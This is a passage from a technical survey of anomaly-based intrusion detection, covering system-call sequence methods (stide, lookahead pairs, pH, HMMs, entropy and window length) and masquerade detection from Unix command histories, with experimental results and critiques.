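### Attacks on sendmail and lpr

For the baseline, Forrest and colleagues created 112 email messages meant to exercise every normal mode of sendmail. They varied the length from one line to 300,000 bytes, sent messages singly and in bursts of up to 20, and included encrypted content, forwarding, bounced mail and holiday replies. Sendmail made over 1.5 million system calls to handle these messages. With a window of six, the calls reduced to about 1,500 database entries, each a pair of calls at a particular distance. Unix had about 180 system calls, so about 162,000 entries were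 possible across five distances, and normal mail used less than 1% of them. In a log of 10,000 calls, virtually no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls.

The researchers then ran four attacks, three of them on sendmail:

- Sunsendmailcp uses a command-line option to make sendmail append a message to a file of the attacker's choice, which can give a local user root access.
- The syslog attack makes sendmail log an overlong error message, which overwrites part of the running program with the attacker's own code.
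- The decode attack sends mail to an old alias that passes it to a file-unpacking program, which then overwrites a file that the attacker names (if its permissions let anyone write to it).
- Lprcp attacks lpr, the printing program, which had a separate database. Old versions of lpr reused the same 1,000 names for queue files, so the attacker queues a link to the victim's file, waits for the counter to come round again and prints a replacement over it.

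They also traced two attacks that failed because the system had patches against them, and a forwarding loop, in which two mail accounts forward to each other for ever. Such a loop is not malicious, but it can slow down the machines involved. For comparison, they scored normal runs of other programs against sendmail's database. At a window length of six, the results were:

| Trace | Unknown pairs | Share of all pairs |
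|---|---|---|
| sunsendmailcp | 95 | 4.1% |
| syslog (four runs) | 137 to 470 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| decode | 24 | 0.3% |
| lprcp (lpr database) | 12 | 1.4% |
| Two failed attacks | 36 and 157 | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Forwarding loop | 58 | 1.8% |
| httpd, a web server | 436 | 4.8% |
| finger, which looks up users | 27 | 4.9% |
| ls -l, which lists files | 304 | 32.1% |

The other programs ranged from about 5% to 32%, all higher than any attack. This is understandable, since a subverted sendmail still spends most of its time on its normal work. But the percentages exaggerate the difference. The decode attack produced 24 unknown pairs, almost as many as finger's 27, but its percentage is much lower because its trace contained roughly 8,000 pairs and finger's only about 550.

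Normal mail scored zero because Forrest and colleagues added any unknown pair it produced to the database. They set no threshold and did not measure false alarms on mail that had not been used to build the database. The experiment therefore showed that these attacks leave traces in the order of system calls, but not how often legitimate use leaves similar traces.

### Whole sequences and nearest matches

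Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, replaced the pairs with windows of ten consecutive calls. A window counts as normal only if that exact sequence occurred in the baseline. This fixed-window method became known as stide (sequence time-delay embedding), after the software the group released. The sendmail database held 1,318 sequences in about nine kilobytes.

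Matching whole windows of calls is stricter than matching lookahead pairs. Suppose a baseline contains the runs open-read-close, stat-read-mmap and open-fstat-mmap. The run open-read-mmap is new, but each of its pairs appears in the baseline at the same distance, so it passes the lookahead-pair test but fails when whole windows of three calls are compared.

Hofmeyr and colleagues also changed the score. A server process may run for months, so a count of mismatches would grow indefinitely, and a percentage would dilute an attack as it did with decode. Since the unusual calls in an intrusion tend to come in bursts, they measured how odd the oddest window is. Wespi and colleagues later scored their fixed windows in the same way, by the largest number of positions in which any window differs from its nearest match. With d for the number of differing positions (the Hamming distance), the score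 S of a trace is:

d_min(i) = smallest d(i, j) over all normal sequences j

S = largest d_min(i) in the trace, divided by the window length

In the eight-call example with windows of four, the altered trace has five windows. Four are new, and each differs from a known window in one of its four positions, so S is 1/4. Hofmeyr and colleagues admit that they have no theoretical justification for this distance measure. It treats every substitution as equally serious because there is no obvious way to tell how similar two system calls are.

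The measure still worked well on the attacks that Hofmeyr and colleagues tested. The syslog attack scored 0.7, as did a new attack on a misconfigured file-transfer server. Sunsendmailcp scored 0.6 and lprcp 0.5. Normal runs of finger, ping and ps scored 0.6 against sendmail's database, so by this measure the most anomalous part of an attack was about as unusual as a different program's normal behaviour. The decode attack remained the hardest to detect, and its weakest run had only seven unknown windows and a score of 0.2. Increasing the window length beyond six hardly changed detection, a limit that other researchers later explained. Hofmeyr and colleagues chose ten to leave a margin.

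### False alarms from real print jobs

To measure false alarms, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded lpr in live use at two sites. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they traced 2,766 print jobs on 77 machines over two weeks. At the University of New Mexico, they traced 1,234 jobs on one machine over 13 weeks. The MIT database grew to 876 sequences and the New Mexico one to 569. Artificial test jobs had produced only 198, so at least 678 of the MIT sequences were new. For windows of six, the two live databases shared only 141 sequences, 40% of New Mexico's and 29% of MIT's. Both still detected the lprcp attack, with the same score of 0.4 and almost the same unknown sequences.

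The detector raised an alarm when a window differed from every normal sequence in at least four of its ten positions, the strictest requirement that still caught lprcp. The researchers drew 700 MIT jobs at random for the baseline, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, a draft of the same study, give these figures:

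| Baseline | False alarms per print job | Per day at MIT |
|---|---|---|
| 700 random jobs | 0.01 ± 0.004 | about 2 |
| 1,400 random jobs | 0.005 ± 0.002 | about 1 |
| First 700 jobs in order | 0.004 | about 1 |

One alarm a day from 77 machines is the rate for a single program, and every other monitored program would add its own alarms. The threshold also depends on one known attack. It would have missed anything as faint as the weakest decode run, and a threshold low enough to catch that would have raised more false alarms. Hofmeyr and colleagues are reluctant to conclude much from one program and one intrusion.

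The investigated alarms all had unusual causes. One job was so large that lpr ran out of disk space for its log. Other alarms came from a machine that lacked the file lpr uses to contact the printing service, so the jobs probably never printed. An administrator would want to know about both problems. Printing through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) also raised alarms, though this was harmless. In the test that used the first 700 jobs, half the alarms came from the missing file and half from symbolic links.

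The group's move to whole sequences probably increased false alarms. In *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, Inoue and Somayaji (2007) ran both methods on the group's old recordings, counting any unknown pair or window as an alarm. For a server that translates domain names into network addresses, they used 21 days as the baseline and 12 for testing. With windows of six calls, lookahead pairs produced 0.26 false alarms a day and whole sequences produced 9.07. With windows of ten, the rates were 0.94 and 34.24. On the MIT print jobs, however, the two methods were practically equal at both lengths, which Inoue and Somayaji attribute to a small baseline drawn from many machines.

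Lookahead pairs raise fewer alarms because they accept combinations of calls that never occurred in the baseline. With the name server's baseline, the whole-sequence method accepts 958 runs of six calls, while lookahead pairs accept about 9.4 million. This gives an attacker far more freedom to build an attack from accepted runs. Inoue and Somayaji conclude that pairs are the better model for intrusion detection, but their comparison measures false alarms. They base the claim that pairs catch as many attacks on the group's earlier experiments, which included only a handful of attacks.

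### Slowing down a suspicious process

These experiments all analysed recorded traces. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) instead built a detector into the Linux kernel, where it checks every system call of every program as it happens. They named it pH, for process homeostasis, after the small corrections living things make to keep their internal state steady. It uses lookahead pairs with a window of six, which they chose for simplicity and speed.

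Somayaji and Forrest thought that false alarms would never disappear, because new but legitimate situations keep arising on computers. An automatic response must therefore do little harm when it is mistaken. Killing a legitimate process does real harm, but delaying it for a fraction of a second usually does little. A long enough delay makes network connections time out and has much the same effect as killing the process.

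For each process, pH counts how many of the last 128 calls formed an unknown pair with one of the calls just before them. If the count is c, pH delays the next call by a time proportional to 2^c. At the setting Somayaji and Forrest used, one unusual call caused a delay of 0.08 seconds, four caused 0.64 seconds, and ten would cause 41 seconds. The delay applies to normal calls too, until the unusual ones are more than 128 calls old. pH can optionally block a process from starting another program once its count has passed a limit.

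The researchers tested the method on three ways of obtaining root access. For two of them, they had deliberately built a secret master password and a memory flaw into SSH, the remote login service. The third used sendmail to exploit a flaw in Linux itself.

| Attack | Unusual calls | With delays only | With the ban on starting programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH master password | 5 | Attacker logs in, slowly | Attack fails |
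| SSH memory flaw | 4 | Attacker gets a root shell, with 0.64 seconds' delay per call | Attack fails |
| Linux flaw, through sendmail | 47 in one process | Attack stalls for at least two hours | No effect |

The ban works on the SSH attacks because both end with SSH starting a command shell for the intruder. In the third attack, sendmail starts no shell but creates a file that gives root access to whoever runs it later, so only the delays help. With the delays alone, two intruders got in.

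Checking every system call added about 4.7 microseconds to simple calls that normally take one or two. But compiling the Linux kernel took only 4% longer, and the frame rate of the video game Quake 2 hardly changed.

### pH on the authors' own computers

Somayaji and Forrest also installed pH on their own machines. It learns while it runs. It checks calls against one table of pairs and continuously updates a second. When a program has made enough calls and few new pairs have appeared, pH copies the second table over the first, and from then on it can delay that program. If a burst of unusual calls is large enough, pH discards what it has been learning so that an attack does not become part of the baseline.

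Privileged programs such as login, sendmail and cron (which runs scheduled jobs) reached a stable table after a day or two and caused few alarms. Netscape, a web browser, and Emacs, a text editor, behaved so variably that they tended never to reach one, and pH neither delayed nor protected them.

pH had trouble with programs that seemed stable too soon. A desktop clock and a battery monitor make huge numbers of nearly identical calls, so pH quickly treated their baselines as complete. When the user moved a window or switched desktops, the programs did something new and pH slowed them down. The same happened to the X server, the privileged program that controls the display, where a delay could freeze the user's whole session. Starting and stopping the X server a few times beforehand gave pH most of the data it needed. Somayaji and Forrest concluded that the decision to trust a baseline should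 also depend on elapsed time, since a million calls made in one quiet afternoon are weak evidence of how a program behaves during the rest of the week.

*Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2002) reports longer trials, including 22 days on a workstation. In the best case, false alarms required the user to step in only once every five days. That rate is tolerable for the researcher who built the system, but a user unfamiliar with system calls may not know what to do when a false alarm freezes the screen.

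Somayaji and Forrest point out that an attacker could exploit pH's response by provoking harmless but unusual behaviour in a program, so that pH slows it down for everyone. The prototype also let any user read the stored tables, which would help an attacker build an attack from normal calls.

### Attacks that consist of normal calls

Some attacks leave a normal trace without being designed to. In a race-condition attack, a root process creates a file, and the attacker takes control of the file before the process restricts access to it. If the process detects no error, it makes its usual system calls, and its trace is the same as in a normal run. Forrest and colleagues did not expect to detect such attacks, and using whole sequences in 1998 did not change this.

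They also expected to miss an intruder who logs in with another person's password. The login program receives a valid password and behaves normally, as do the root processes that the intruder uses afterwards. Any evidence is in what the intruder does with the account, so Forrest and colleagues suggest building profiles of users. Hofmeyr and colleagues considered probabilities an unnecessary complication for modelling privileged programs, but thought that their simple table might have succeeded only because system calls are so regular, and that modelling users' behaviour might require probabilities.

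## Case 2: choosing the model and the sequence length

Hofmeyr and colleagues thought a table of known sequences was enough to monitor privileged programs, but they had not compared it with statistical models. They also could not explain why windows shorter than six calls missed one of their attacks. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (1999) compared the table with statistical models in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* by running four methods on the same traces.

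### Four methods on the same traces

The traces contained about 91 million normal system calls, compared with 1.5 million in the 1996 experiment on sendmail. Most came from programs in everyday use, including print jobs from two universities, a month of a name server's activity and 71,760 traces from a working mail server. The attacks included buffer overflows (which overwrite part of a running program's memory), programs with a hidden back door, and attempts to exhaust a machine's memory or network connections. The mail server had no known vulnerability, so its traces served only to measure false alarms.

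Each method learnt from some of the normal traces and then looked for mismatches in new ones:

- Stide works as before, here with windows of six calls, and each unknown window is a mismatch.
- T-stide also counts a known window as a mismatch if it makes up less than 0.001% of the baseline.
- RIPPER, a rule-learning program, derives rules that predict the sixth call from some of the five before it. A call is a mismatch if it breaks a rule that was right more than 80% of the time in training.
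- A hidden Markov model (HMM) assumes that the program moves between states that the log does not show. Each state has one set of probabilities for the next state and another for the call it produces. A call is a mismatch if the model could have produced it only through an improbable step.

The first three methods raise an alarm only when the last 20 windows contain a minimum number of mismatches, whereas the HMM raises one after a single improbable call.

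| Method | Alarm threshold | Average detection | Training time, largest data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| stide | 6 of the last 20 windows | 96.9% | a few hours |
| t-stide | 4 of the last 20 windows | 96.9% | a few hours |
| RIPPER | 2 of the last 20 windows | 95.3% | a few hours |
| HMM | probability below 0.001 | 96.9% | about two months |

The gap between 95.3% and 96.9% comes from a single trace. RIPPER missed three traces and each of the other methods missed two, all from a login program with a back door. The test was unusually strict because some of the back-door traces recorded ordinary users who logged in without using the back door, so the foreign code never ran.

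Warrender and colleagues measured false alarms as a share of individual decisions. A typical trace has very roughly a thousand calls, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about one alarm per trace, and a usable detector needs a far lower rate. T-stide was consistently the worst. Its median rate across the programs stayed above 1 in 100,000 at every threshold, while the other three methods each got below that at some thresholds. None of the three was best on every program. The HMM was the most accurate on average, but they concluded that weaker methods probably suffice, because system calls are regular enough for simple models.

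The HMM's small lead may not be real. One misplaced call affects up to six overlapping windows but counts only once for the HMM, which makes its false-alarm rate look better than it should. On the print jobs, most of the HMM's states were used to model how often a job repeats a read followed by a write, so the researchers had to build a read-write loop into the model by hand to free states for everything else. They did not test the differences for statistical significance, and they thought one more data set might change the ranking.

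The HMM had one advantage. If a program makes the same call once, three times or four times in a row in the baseline, an HMM will probably accept two in a row, whereas stide reports a mismatch. In these data, such mismatches were always false alarms.

False-alarm rates differed more between programs than between methods, often by orders of magnitude. Sendmail and the New Mexico print jobs had the highest rates, although sendmail had the largest baseline. Warrender and colleagues attributed this to the complexity of the programs and their surroundings, and concluded that choosing what to record matters more than choosing the model.

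### Rare overall and rare in context

The failure of t-stide is evidence against using one kind of frequency, a window's share of the whole baseline, rather than against using probabilities at all. Sendmail's baseline contained 2.3 million calls, so with a cut-off of 0.001%, t-stide counted any normal window that had occurred fewer than about 23 times as a mismatch. In the login program's baseline of 8,894 calls, a single occurrence was about 0.01%, which is above the cut-off, so t-stide was identical to stide there. Warrender and colleagues point out that a few very common sequences can make all the others look rare. For example, most of the long trace of xlock, a screen-locking program, was the same five calls repeated.

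The n-gram models described earlier instead measure how often a call follows the calls just before it. Suppose a monthly clean-up routine has run five times in a baseline of a million windows, always with the same six calls. It makes up 0.0005% of the baseline, so t-stide counts it as a mismatch. But if the sixth call always followed the first five calls in the baseline, its conditional probability is 1 before smoothing, and it adds no surprise.

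T-stide's cut-off may help when the baseline contains attacks, since an attack that appears only once or twice is still rare. *Using a Neural Network to Detect Anomalies given an N-gram Profile* (2021) cites a later experiment in which t-stide did better than in Warrender's comparison because the training data were noisy.

### Conditional entropy and sequence length

Lee and Xiang looked for a way to choose the sequence length from normal data, without building and testing a detector at every length. They measured the conditional entropy of the last call in a sequence of length n, given the n-1 calls before it:

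H(X | Y) = -Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(x | y)

Here y stands for the first n-1 calls and x for the call that follows. Suppose that after a close, a program opens another file half the time and exits half the time, so the uncertainty about the next call is 1 bit. If the program always opens a file after read-close and always exits after write-close, looking back two calls instead of one reduces the uncertainty to zero.

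Lee and Xiang tried every sequence length from 3 to 19 calls on the New Mexico group's sendmail traces. The conditional entropy never exceeded 0.7 bits and became very small once the sequences reached six or seven calls. They then used RIPPER to predict the last call of each sequence at each length. On normal traces, the share of calls it predicted wrongly fell with length, as the entropy did. From length six upwards, the error rates on attack traces were in a clearly separate, higher range, so Lee and Xiang recommend raising an alarm based on the error rate of a whole trace rather than on a single wrong prediction.

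By this measure alone, a sequence length of six is better than four, and 14 is better than six. But checking time grew linearly with length, so Lee and Xiang divided accuracy by checking time, estimating accuracy as one minus the conditional entropy. If checking time is proportional to length, going from six calls to twelve raises this ratio only if accuracy more than doubles, which is impossible once accuracy is above 50%.

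The same calculation can help decide how much detail to keep. Lee and Xiang used sendmail audit records from a simulated network that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built to test intrusion detectors. They added the location of the file each call touched, recorded only as "system", "user" or "other". This lowered the entropy and the prediction errors, but too little to justify the extra processing.

Lee and Xiang also used these records to test relative conditional entropy (the divergence described earlier, averaged over contexts), their check on whether a model fits new data. At Lincoln Laboratory, the relative conditional entropy between the first 80% of the traces and the rest was clearly higher for incoming mail than for outgoing mail, though all the values were below 0.025. In line with this, the model made clearly more prediction errors on the later incoming traces than on those it had learnt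 from, but not on the later outgoing traces.

The entropy curve is less trustworthy. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) calculated the same curve for 100,000 random symbols from an alphabet of 53. It fell to zero at length six, with a bend much like the one in the sendmail data, although the sequence was unpredictable.

This happens because 53 symbols allow about 418 million different runs of five. In a sample of 100,000, almost every run of five occurs only once, so the symbol after it appears certain, even though the true uncertainty at every step is log₂ 53, or 5.7 bits. Lee and Xiang's predictions also improved with length on traces that RIPPER had not learnt from. Random data could not have produced that improvement, so sendmail really is regular. But entropy calculated on the baseline alone can be low either because the behaviour is regular or because there is too little data.

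Eskin, Lee and Stolfo avoided this problem in *Modeling System Calls for Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Window Sizes* by splitting the traces in two. They took the counts from one part, calculated the entropy on the other, and then swapped the parts. Contexts that are too long now raise the entropy, because many contexts in one part never occurred in the other, which leaves the model no counts to predict from. For most programs, the entropy fell and then rose again as the context grew, and the length with the lowest entropy generally matched the fixed window length that detected attacks best. On random data, the expected entropy would never drop below 5.7 bits.

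### The shortest sequence missing from the baseline

Entropy cannot explain why stide needed six calls, because stide does not use probabilities. Tan and Maxion showed this with 11 pairs of artificial data sets that ranged from highly regular to completely random. Each test set contained one symbol that was absent from the baseline. Stide found it at every level of regularity and raised no false alarms.

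Their explanation rests on what they call a minimal foreign sequence. A sequence is foreign if it never occurred in the baseline, and minimal if every shorter sequence inside it did occur. Take a baseline of two short traces:

- open, read, close
- stat, read, write

A new trace consists of the calls open, read, write. With a window of two, stide finds open-read in the first baseline trace and read-write in the second, so it reports no mismatch. With a window of three, it finds open-read-write in neither trace and reports a mismatch. The minimal foreign sequence is three calls long, so no shorter window can detect it.

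Any longer window that contains those three calls is also unknown, because a baseline that contained the window would also contain the three calls. A minimal foreign sequence of length m therefore produces up to w-m+1 mismatches when the window length w is at least m, and none when w is smaller.

Tan and Maxion then searched 11 attack traces from the sendmail data. In ten of them, the shortest foreign sequence was only two calls long. The other trace, from the decode attack, contained a single minimal foreign sequence of six calls: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. The first five of these calls had occurred together in normal mail, and so had the last five. Stide therefore needed a window of six to catch every attack, although a window of two was enough for the other ten traces. Stillerman and colleagues had already found, somewhat to their surprise, that a window of two worked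 as well as six on their own data.

The shortest window that catches every attack in a set is therefore the largest of their individual minimum lengths. Here ten attacks have a minimum of two and one has a minimum of six, so the window must be six. Nobody can find this length from the baseline alone, because foreign sequences by definition do not occur in normal traces, and the next attack may need a longer window.

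A window longer than necessary makes more normal behaviour look new, as Inoue and Somayaji's name-server test showed. Tan and Maxion argue that the only drawback is the extra computing power, but this is true only for detecting known attacks.

A model that uses probabilities can sometimes detect a foreign sequence with a window shorter than the sequence. Tan and Maxion compared stide with a Markov detector, a kind of n-gram model. They planted foreign sequences of lengths two to nine in artificial data and tried windows of two to 15, making 112 combinations. Stide missed all 28 in which the window was shorter than the sequence. The Markov detector missed none, because the planted sequences consisted of known but rare pieces.

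Detection would be harder in practice than in this test. Apart from the planted sequence, the test data contained only the most common sequences in the baseline, so rare but harmless behaviour, which real programs produce plenty of, could not cause a false alarm. A short-window Markov model would also be unlikely to assign a low probability to a foreign sequence made entirely of common pieces.

Tan and Maxion acknowledge that they knew of no analysis showing that the attack itself produced the six calls in the decode example. Another event during the recording might have caused them, or they might be a normal sequence that the baseline was too small to include. In either case, the alarm that made six the standard window length would have been false. Their preliminary results also suggested that an attacker who knows the baseline can alter an attack so that its shortest foreign sequence is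 longer than the window.

### Windows that change length

A single window length is a compromise, because a program's next call may depend on two earlier calls at one point in its code and on eight at another. Eskin and colleagues explain this with a call graph, a map of the routes a program can take through its code. A short sequence may match several places in the graph, so it does not show where the program is. A long sequence identifies the place but crosses several branches, so the baseline may contain few examples of that exact route.

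Some branches change only one call. In an example from Eskin and colleagues, a program can make either of these runs:

- ioctl, mmap, open, mmap, unlink
- ioctl, mmap, close, mmap, unlink

With a fixed window of five, the model counts the two runs separately and has fewer examples of each to learn from. If it ignores the middle call, it can pool the examples and learn that `unlink` follows in both cases.

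Nobody knows in advance how far to look back or which calls to ignore, so Eskin and colleagues used a sparse Markov transducer, which predicts each call with a weighted average over many trees. Each tree specifies which earlier calls matter for each recent history. After every call in the baseline, the program multiplies each tree's weight by the probability the tree assigned to that call. If one tree assigns ten calls in a row a probability of 0.5 each and another assigns them 0.25 each, the first tree's weight grows by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, relative to the second. An efficient algorithm does this without handling the enormous number of trees one by one.

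The researchers tested the method on seven sets of traces, three from Lincoln Laboratory and four from New Mexico. It generally detected more attacks than stide and t-stide at the same false-alarm rate, and in most cases more than predictors with fixed windows of three, five or seven. Eskin and colleagues attribute its advantage over stide mostly to setting the threshold on a probability instead of a number of mismatches, which helped even when the windows were the same length.

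This supports conditional probabilities more strongly than t-stide's failure counts against them, but the data sets were small. For eject, a program that ejects disks, there were only seven normal traces, with 1,278 calls in total. A single false alarm would be a rate of 0.08%, and the published curves stop at 0.05%. The eject comparison therefore shows only what each method detected with no false alarms.

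### Which data suit n-grams

Programs produce unusually regular logs. Wressnegger, Schwenk and colleagues (2013), in *A Close Look on n-Grams in Intrusion Detection*, propose three measurements for deciding whether n-gram anomaly detection suits a particular kind of data:

- Perturbation is the share of n-grams in a new normal trace that never occurred in training. If it stays high however much data the model has, ordinary behaviour will always look strange.
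- Density is the number of different n-grams in the data divided by the number that the alphabet allows. If it is close to 1, almost everything is normal and an attack has little chance of producing anything new.
- Variability is the entropy of the data divided by its maximum. A value of 1 means that the data are random and offer no pattern to learn.

The researchers tested the criteria on web requests and on JavaScript, the code that web pages run in a browser. They compared Anagram, a detector that scores an item by its share of unknown n-grams, with a version also trained on known attacks.

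| Data | Unseen n-grams after training | Attacks detected, normal baseline only | Attacks detected, with known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web requests | near 0 | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| JavaScript, text of the code | near 0 | 63.1% | 82.9% |
| JavaScript, record of what the code did | 5–10% | 0.0% | 81.5% |

All the detection rates are for a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The record of what the code did includes variable names and strings from each page, so its alphabet keeps growing. In the text of the code, the researchers replaced such details with general symbols, which brought perturbation close to zero. Lee and Xiang had done much the same with file names. However, too much simplification raises density and can give attacks and normal behaviour the same n-grams.

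The JavaScript results give another reason to check before lengthening windows. Anagram detected 63.1% of attacks from the text of the code with runs of four symbols, but only 15.9% with runs of seven.

Wressnegger and colleagues also measured 25,797 system-call traces from Lincoln Laboratory. Perturbation quickly fell close to zero, and variability was lower than for web requests, file transfers or the text of JavaScript code. This supports Warrender's explanation of why simple methods did so well. However, Wressnegger's team did not run a detector on these traces, which they acknowledge are outdated and much criticised.

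### Newer system-call collections

Tan and Maxion's rule applies to any data, because it follows from the way stide compares windows. Whether simple tables perform well depends on the programs and the attacks, and they have done worse on more recent datasets.

ADFA-LD, a widely used collection of Linux traces, records only system call numbers. Creech and Hu produced one of the best-known results on it. They used a grammar to build "phrases" from system calls and gave these to a neural-network classifier, as *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) explains. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that adapts to its detectors, tested a sequence model on ADFA-LD with pairs of calls as its symbols, and its detection rates were well below Creech and Hu's. *Whetstones* attributes the gap to the features, since Creech and Hu's phrases can combine non-adjacent calls.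 This fits Warrender's view that the choice of data matters more than the model, but Creech and Hu also used a different classifier, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

According to FKIE-CAD, a German security research group that catalogues such collections, the 2019 version of the Leipzig Intrusion Detection Data Set (LID-DS) records the thread (a strand of execution within a process) behind each call and the data the call handled, as well as its name. An engineer can therefore separate threads whose calls would otherwise mix in a single trace. However, the normal activity is synthetic, and each simulation lasts 30 seconds, which is too short to reveal false alarms caused by slow changes in a network or its users. Warrender and colleagues suspected that such changes caused the poor results on 15 months of print jobs.

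The 2021 version of LID-DS contains different attacks from the earlier one. Grimmer's *LID-DS 2021* reports that a variant of stide detected fewer attacks and raised more false alarms on the newer version. A method that compared favourably with HMMs in 1999 can therefore perform worse when the programs and attacks change, even within one family of data sets.

More recent work on LID-DS mostly compares new detectors with neural networks that predict the next call. *LIGHT-HIDS* (2025) does this on two parts of the collection, but it scores the networks by the highest probability they gave to any call, whether or not that call occurred. If a network confidently predicted a read, its score would be the same whether the program then read a file or deleted it. The comparison therefore does not show how well cross-entropy, which uses the probability given to the call that occurred, would have done.

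## Case 3: commands and sessions of human users

Forrest and colleagues expected system-call monitoring to miss an intruder who logs in with another person's password. Security researchers call such an intruder a masquerader, and masquerade detection tries to establish whether the person using an account is its owner.

A table of sendmail's system calls covers every legitimate run of sendmail, whoever sends the mail, but a detector that profiles a user has to flag even a colleague's ordinary work as anomalous. Its baseline is therefore limited to one person's history. People are also less predictable than programs. The commands of the student programmers whom Caldeira and colleagues recorded had a cross-entropy several times the conditional entropy of sendmail's calls, although the comparison is rough because the alphabets differ.

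### Command profiles of eight Unix users

Unix users traditionally type commands into a shell, a program that can save a history of them. Lane's *Hidden Markov Models for Human/Computer Interface Modeling* gives the example of a user who has always made repetitive changes to files by hand. If powerful text-processing tools such as awk suddenly appear in that user's history, someone with more technical skill may be using the account.

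An earlier detector, described in Lane and Brodley's *Detecting the Abnormal* (1997), kept a library of command sequences that the account's owner had typed and measured how similar each new sequence of the same length was to those in the library. This resembles the nearest-match score that Hofmeyr and colleagues used for system calls. The detector learnt only from the owner's commands and could usually distinguish the owner from an intruder. Lane and Brodley kept the library small by discarding sequences with a rule adapted from how operating systems free memory, and this did not reduce accuracy.

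Lane then replaced the library with a hidden Markov model (HMM), using the command histories of eight Unix users over more than two years. Lane treated each typed word as a symbol but replaced file names with their count, so a command naming two files contained a symbol for "two files". This cut the alphabet from over 35,000 symbols to just over 2,500 and greatly improved recognition. But a bigram model would still have required estimates for 6.25 million transitions, and Lane built each profile from only 1,000 symbols. An HMM needs fewer probabilities because many commands can share a state. It can also represent the same command in different contexts, such as when a user opens a text editor for source code and for conference papers.

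Lane used the next 1,000 symbols to set the thresholds and the following 3,000 to test the profile. Lane did this at three places in each user's history and scored every run of 100 symbols by its probability. A lower threshold caught improbable runs. An upper threshold was meant to catch replay attacks, in which an intruder records the owner's commands and repeats them with a few hostile ones added, so the input fits the profile suspiciously well. Lane allotted half of the permitted false alarms to the upper threshold.

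The detector raised more false alarms than these thresholds should have allowed. For one user, settings meant to give false-alarm rates of 0.5% to 10% gave rates of 8.3% to 18.3%. Lane attributes this to a change in the user's habits or tasks since the training period. Users tended to change their behaviour most at the start of a semester.

Lane also measured how many symbols passed before an alarm. For the same user, the interval was nearly ten times as long when the owner was typing as when someone else was. Lane argues that mediocre detection may be acceptable because the detector only has to catch an intruder once. But an owner who works long enough will eventually trigger an alarm too, and owners use their accounts far more than intruders do.

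The detector failed in opposite ways for two users. The user whom Lane calls USER4 kept separate windows open for separate tasks, and some sessions ran to over 2,000 commands, so the training data might cover one task and the threshold data another. Because USER4's threshold data fitted the profile badly, the thresholds became so wide that the detector accepted almost everyone as USER4. For USER1, the threshold data in one test closely matched the training data but the later test data did not, so the detector often rejected USER1. In both cases, 2,000 consecutive symbols were too small a sample of the user's normal behaviour.

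### Order and frequency

If people differ mainly in which commands they use, a detector could ignore the order and compare frequencies. Yeung and Ding tested this in *Host-Based Intrusion Detection Using Dynamic and Static Behavioral Models*, using system calls from four Unix programs and shell commands from eight users at Purdue University. Their dynamic model was an HMM, which takes order into account, and their static model was a list of how often each system call or command occurred.

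To compare a new trace with the static model, they used a measure that they call cross-entropy, although it is not the average surprisal of a sequence. If P_i is the share of symbol i in the baseline and Q_i its share in the new trace, the measure is

C(P, Q) = Σ (Q_i - P_i) log (Q_i / P_i)

Multiplying out the brackets gives D(Q‖P) + D(P‖Q), the divergence between the two distributions in both directions. Suppose a user's commands are normally 50% ls (list files), 30% vi (edit) and 20% make (build a program), and a new session has 20%, 30% and 50%. With base-2 logarithms, the score is

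(-0.3) × (-1.32) + 0 + 0.3 × 1.32 = 0.79 bits

A session scores zero if it uses each command in its usual proportion, whatever the order. Unlike average surprisal, the formula has no entropy term, so users do not score higher just because their behaviour is irregular. Estimating a divergence from one trace is more practical here because estimating the frequencies of single commands takes much less data than estimating the transitions between them.

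The dynamic model did better on system calls, and the static model on shell commands. The static model's performance there was also close to published results for instance-based learning, the approach Lane and Brodley's library uses, and it needed much less computation and storage.

Yeung and Ding's experiment did not isolate order, so it does not establish that order identifies programs while vocabulary identifies people. They trained the HMM on short sequences and kept only one copy of each distinct sequence. A sequence that a user typed every day therefore counted no more than one typed once, so the HMM lost much of the frequency information that the static model used. The interpretation is still plausible, since a program's code fixes the order of its calls, while a user can often check mail before or after editing a file. The system-call result is also limited because, for two of the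 four programs, they had so little normal data that they used all of it for training, which left no new normal traces on which to measure false alarms.

Lane made a fairer comparison, between a single-state HMM and a 50-state HMM, using the same training data and the same kind of score. The single-state model treats every symbol as independent of the ones before it, so it captures only symbol frequencies. The 50-state model was much better at detecting other users. It was only about one percentage point better on average at accepting the owner, where it scored higher in 61 of 120 measurements, or about half.

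The order of commands therefore carries some information about a person, but that information may be fairly coarse. A model with only two states was slightly better than the 50-state model at detecting other users, though worse at accepting the owner. Two states can represent few specific sequences of commands, but they can distinguish, say, a stretch of programming from a stretch of writing, which may account for much of the benefit of modelling order. The best number of states varied by user. It was one for the repetitive USER4 and 15 for a user who often chained several commands together.

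*A Hybrid High-order Markov Chain Model for Computer Intrusion Detection* (Ju and Vardi, 1999) combines the two kinds of information. It profiles a user mostly with a Markov chain in which each command depends on several previous ones, and occasionally with a model that treats commands as independent.

### Other users in place of intruders

None of the eight Purdue histories contains an intrusion. Lane tested each user's profile on the other seven users' commands and counted every rejection as a successful detection. Records of the commands typed during real attacks were hard to find, and Purdue's security research centre had asked for examples and received none.

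Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, collected a larger set of Unix commands from 50 users and inserted commands from other people, who acted as masqueraders. They ran the experiment blind so that knowledge of where the inserted commands were could not influence the detectors' design. They compared six methods, including high-order Markov models and data compression. A compressor uses fewer bits for predictable input, so the length of its output is another measure of surprise.

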